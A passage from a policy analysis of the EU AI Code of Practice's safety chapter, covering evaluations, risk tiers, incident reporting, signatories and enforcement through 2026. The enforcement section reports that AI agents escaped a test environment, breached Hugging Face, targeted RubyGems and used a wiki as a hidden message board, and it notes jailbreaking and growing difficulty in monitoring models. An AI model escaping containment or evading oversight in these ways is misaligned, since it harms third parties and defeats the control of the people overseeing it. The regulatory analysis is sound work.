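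The company must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release. This was a separate commitment in March and is now in Appendix 3.5, which is just as binding. The appendix allows two exceptions, and a company that uses either must justify it in the Model Report:

- **No suitable evaluator:** The company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
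- **A similarly safe or safer model:** The new model presents no materially different risk scenario from an existing "safe reference model", scores no higher on relevant benchmarks beyond minor gains, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

Any model that was on the market before the code's publication can serve as the reference model, even if it never went through the code's own assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore use an older model that no outsider had tested to exempt a new one of similar ability, but not a much more capable one. Torchio and Goodger expected competition to make outside evaluation the norm, because companies want new models to differ from earlier ones. That is plausible for a company's leading models but less so for its smaller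 and cheaper ones.

After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the testing rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether to proceed

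The company now compares the results with its risk tiers. For biological weapons, it might define one tier as giving useful help to trained scientists and a higher one as enabling a novice to produce a dangerous pathogen. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For risks outside the compulsory four, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

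If the tests place the model just below the higher tier, the company must allow a safety margin before concluding that the model has not reached that tier, because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, and users may get around the safeguards. The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

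The weakness of this procedure is that the company decides what is acceptable and how large the margin should be. The December draft required at least one tier that the company considered unacceptable, while the final text requires only one that the model has not reached. The company must justify its choices to the AI Office, but the code sets no common limit for judging them.

The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as "jailbreaking" (using prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). The company can filter inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or release it to vetted users first.

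The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set RAND's SL3 as the minimum protection against theft. Under the final text, each company defines its own "Security Goal", meaning the attackers that its security must withstand. The final text cites the RAND report only as an example of guidance that a company may compare itself with in the Model Report.

The goal must still cover at least insiders, including AI models, and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The glossary describes these outside attackers as comparable to a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. The third draft described SL3 in similar terms. The final code no longer refers explicitly to SL4 and SL5, but the company must include any other attackers it expects.

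An appendix lists specific safeguards, including encryption, a register of every copy of the model's weights, background checks on staff and isolated environments for running models. A company may substitute others that achieve the same aims if it explains why. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

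The Model Report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, available reports from outside evaluators, and a general account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The company must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, based on a new full assessment, unless the model is unchanged or another exception applies. The third draft had dropped six-monthly reassessment, which Google had objected to, so the final text is stricter on this point.

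A company does not have to send the AI Office its report until the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. Torchio and Goodger called this timing dangerous because regulators might discover a new risk too late, and proposed that companies submit interim reports before release.

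Torchio and Goodger's criticism of the timing is sound. The AI Office sees the Framework earlier, but it describes general policy, not the new model's test results. Companies also do not have to submit a Model Report for a model they use only internally. However, Torchio and Goodger went too far in claiming that the code has no safeguards during development, because it requires companies to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

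### Staff, incidents and publication

The company must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level. It can satisfy the code by having a board committee oversee the risks, heads of research or product manage them, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor this work. That executive may not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the system works.

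The March draft committed companies not to retaliate against workers who report risks. The final code replaces that specific commitment with a requirement to promote a "healthy risk culture", and lists not retaliating as one of seven examples. Another example is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. The new wording is broader in some respects, since it defines retaliation and mentions people who publish information.

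Torchio and Goodger described this as the removal of whistleblower protection and wanted the protection restored. Their description is somewhat too strong, because the code leaves the EU's whistleblower directive and national laws untouched. But Zacherl and the other safety chairs themselves regarded existing legal protection as limited, so the loss of a direct promise matters.

If the company learns that its model contributed, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident, it must report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The same deadlines apply if it reasonably suspects a link:

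| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, though exceptional circumstances can extend it. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks. It submits a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

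A company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model. The March draft already limited publication to what was necessary, so this limit was not a late concession. The company first judges what is necessary, and outsiders who have not seen the full report will find that judgement hard to challenge.

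## Who signed, who refused, and how the code has been applied

The code has no signing deadline, but the Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025, three weeks after the final text came out. It wanted the AI Office to know who intended to follow the code when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only one of the three chapters.

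### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code. According to Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with the European executives who had asked for a pause, and predicted that "over-reach" would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies hoping to build on them. The statement, as Kroet quoted it, did not specify which measures went too far.

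The complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some basis. Article 55 does not explicitly require outside evaluation, as trade associations pointed out during the drafting, and it does not mention board oversight or a "healthy risk culture". But most of the safety chapter details duties that the Act does impose, such as testing, incident reporting and protection against theft. Those duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs, so by refusing it avoided only the measures that the code adds.

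The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because staying outside the code gives a company less certainty. It must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. In its questions and answers on the code, the European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns non-signatories that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

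This supports one version of Kaplan's complaint. If the AI Office uses the code to assess even companies that rejected it, the measures that go beyond the Act are less voluntary than they look. But the Commission offers the gap analysis only as an example, so Meta could still argue its case directly from the Act.

### xAI's partial signature and Google's reservations

On 31 July, xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, by far the longest of the code's three. In a post quoted in Shah's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

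xAI directed its criticism at the AI Act as well as the code, and declining a chapter does nothing about the Act. The company must still meet the Act's documentation and copyright duties and demonstrate this by other adequate means, while for its safety duties it can rely on the code.

The day before xAI's announcement, Google said it would sign the whole code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts. It still feared that the rules might depart from EU copyright law, delay approvals or force companies to reveal trade secrets, but did not say which measures it meant.

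Little in the code supports Google's worry about approvals. The code has no approval step, and a company need not wait for the AI Office to respond to its Model Report. Any delay would come from the company's own assessment and from giving outside evaluators enough time. Google's concern about trade secrets was better founded, since the AI Office receives detailed information about training and safeguards, although the code lets companies keep sensitive details from downstream providers and the public.

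### From 26 signatories to 21

On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed only 21, with xAI shown separately. All seven companies named above were still listed, as was Anthropic.

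The Commission gives no reason for the lower number. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the page doesn't show whether any did. Meta was still not on the list, and xAI still adhered only to the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were also absent from the list.

The total number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely the safety chapter applies, because the list includes both developers of the most advanced models and much smaller firms. The chapter's duties are meant for a handful of providers of models with systemic risk, though other companies can sign it voluntarily.

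### What a signature brought

The Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so signatories could rely on it, though not as conclusive proof. The Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. It also promised that, at first, the AI Office would assume good faith if a signatory had not yet carried out every measure, such as those on cybersecurity, and would help the company catch up.

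During the first year, a company lost little in practice by refusing to sign. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, whether or not a provider had signed. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, described supervision in that period as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission had refused the two-year pause that European companies requested, but the law already gave providers one year without the risk of a fine.

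Signatories also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code more consistently. The Taskforce could matter a good deal because the code leaves terms such as "state of the art" open and lets each company define its own risk tiers. If the Taskforce settles what those terms mean in practice, the companies and the AI Office will make that decision. Copyright holders and civil society groups, which had complained of unequal access during the drafting, presumably have no seat because they are not signatories.

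### The chairs' parting advice

When the code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter issued a joint statement on what the Commission should do next. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reproduces the statement in full on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The chairs' first concern was the number of companies in scope. They had written the chapter on the assumption that the rules on systemic risk would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The chapter, written for the largest laboratories, would then apply to many companies well behind them. The chairs suggested raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capabilities, or giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

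They also wanted regular reviews of the code, perhaps every two years, and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect at once. The Commission adopted the first idea and now promises a review at least every two years. On faster updates, it says only that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process. Signatories would be invited to sign any new version, so a company could apparently decline an update it disliked.

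The chairs backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They recommended copying the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which approaches candidates directly, pays technical experts well above normal government rates and hires quickly. Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. If this is the unit the chairs meant, it had just over a third of the staff they wanted.

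The shortage matters because the code relies on the AI Office to judge long, company-specific justifications. A small team can collect Model Reports but will struggle to rerun the tests behind them. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, another of the chairs' requests.

### Enforcement since August 2026

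Two days before the powers took effect, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety and transparency work matched the code. From 2 August, the Commission could check such accounts. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists its powers by article of the Act:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
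| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through others, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine providers for giving misleading answers or refusing to give access. Before issuing an order under Article 93, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

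The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote that it expected providers to have checked whether their models fell under the rules, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler thus treated the chapters as the reference point for non-signatories too. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

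Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). The code's safety chapter covers all three subjects.

More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. They had either failed to publish the required summary of training data or not answered informal requests. Cornelißen gives a similar figure for both sets of requests combined, so it is unclear how many companies received safety questions. Virkkunen did not name the recipients and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission had warned that Meta and xAI might face more questions than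 full signatories, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether they did.

The requests were the mildest tool available. A company that ignores one risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission sends a second. But in September, Commission spokesman Regnier reminded providers that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

### What the incidents showed about reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). The episode was the first prominent test of the duty to report serious incidents.

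OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. But Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高's article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the formal report came after the blog post, or if it reached the AI Office without Parliament hearing of it.

In September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office had received no formal report of the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

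In the other case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but Cornelißen wrote that the Commission had confirmed to Reuters that it had received a report. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The reports are not public, so outsiders depend on what the Commission chooses to confirm.

The absence of a RubyGems report does not prove a breach of the law. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, wrote that the Act required the report. Euractiv, however, noted that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, and inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

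The code's list of harms with reporting deadlines reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. If a model escaped its test environment but did little damage, the escape might not count as a serious incident, even though it would be an important warning about loss of control. If the company misses the event or judges it harmless, the AI Office may hear of it only from outsiders, as the RubyGems case suggests.

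### Whether the rules reach models in testing

Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on the incidents, because they happened during testing and the AI Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. The Commission holds that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

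The code helps the Commission's argument, at least for signatories. In it, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, explicitly including development before release. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators should examine whether companies are keeping such promises, for instance to reassess risks after a serious incident. But the fines are for violations of the Act, and a voluntary promise cannot extend the Act to activities it exempts. A company that broke its promise would mainly lose its easiest way to demonstrate compliance.

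The AI Office sent formal requests to both companies after it found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November, the Commission had asked for further details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

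Uuk also described an open letter in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement of the Act and the code. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves, for example on computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

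On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.
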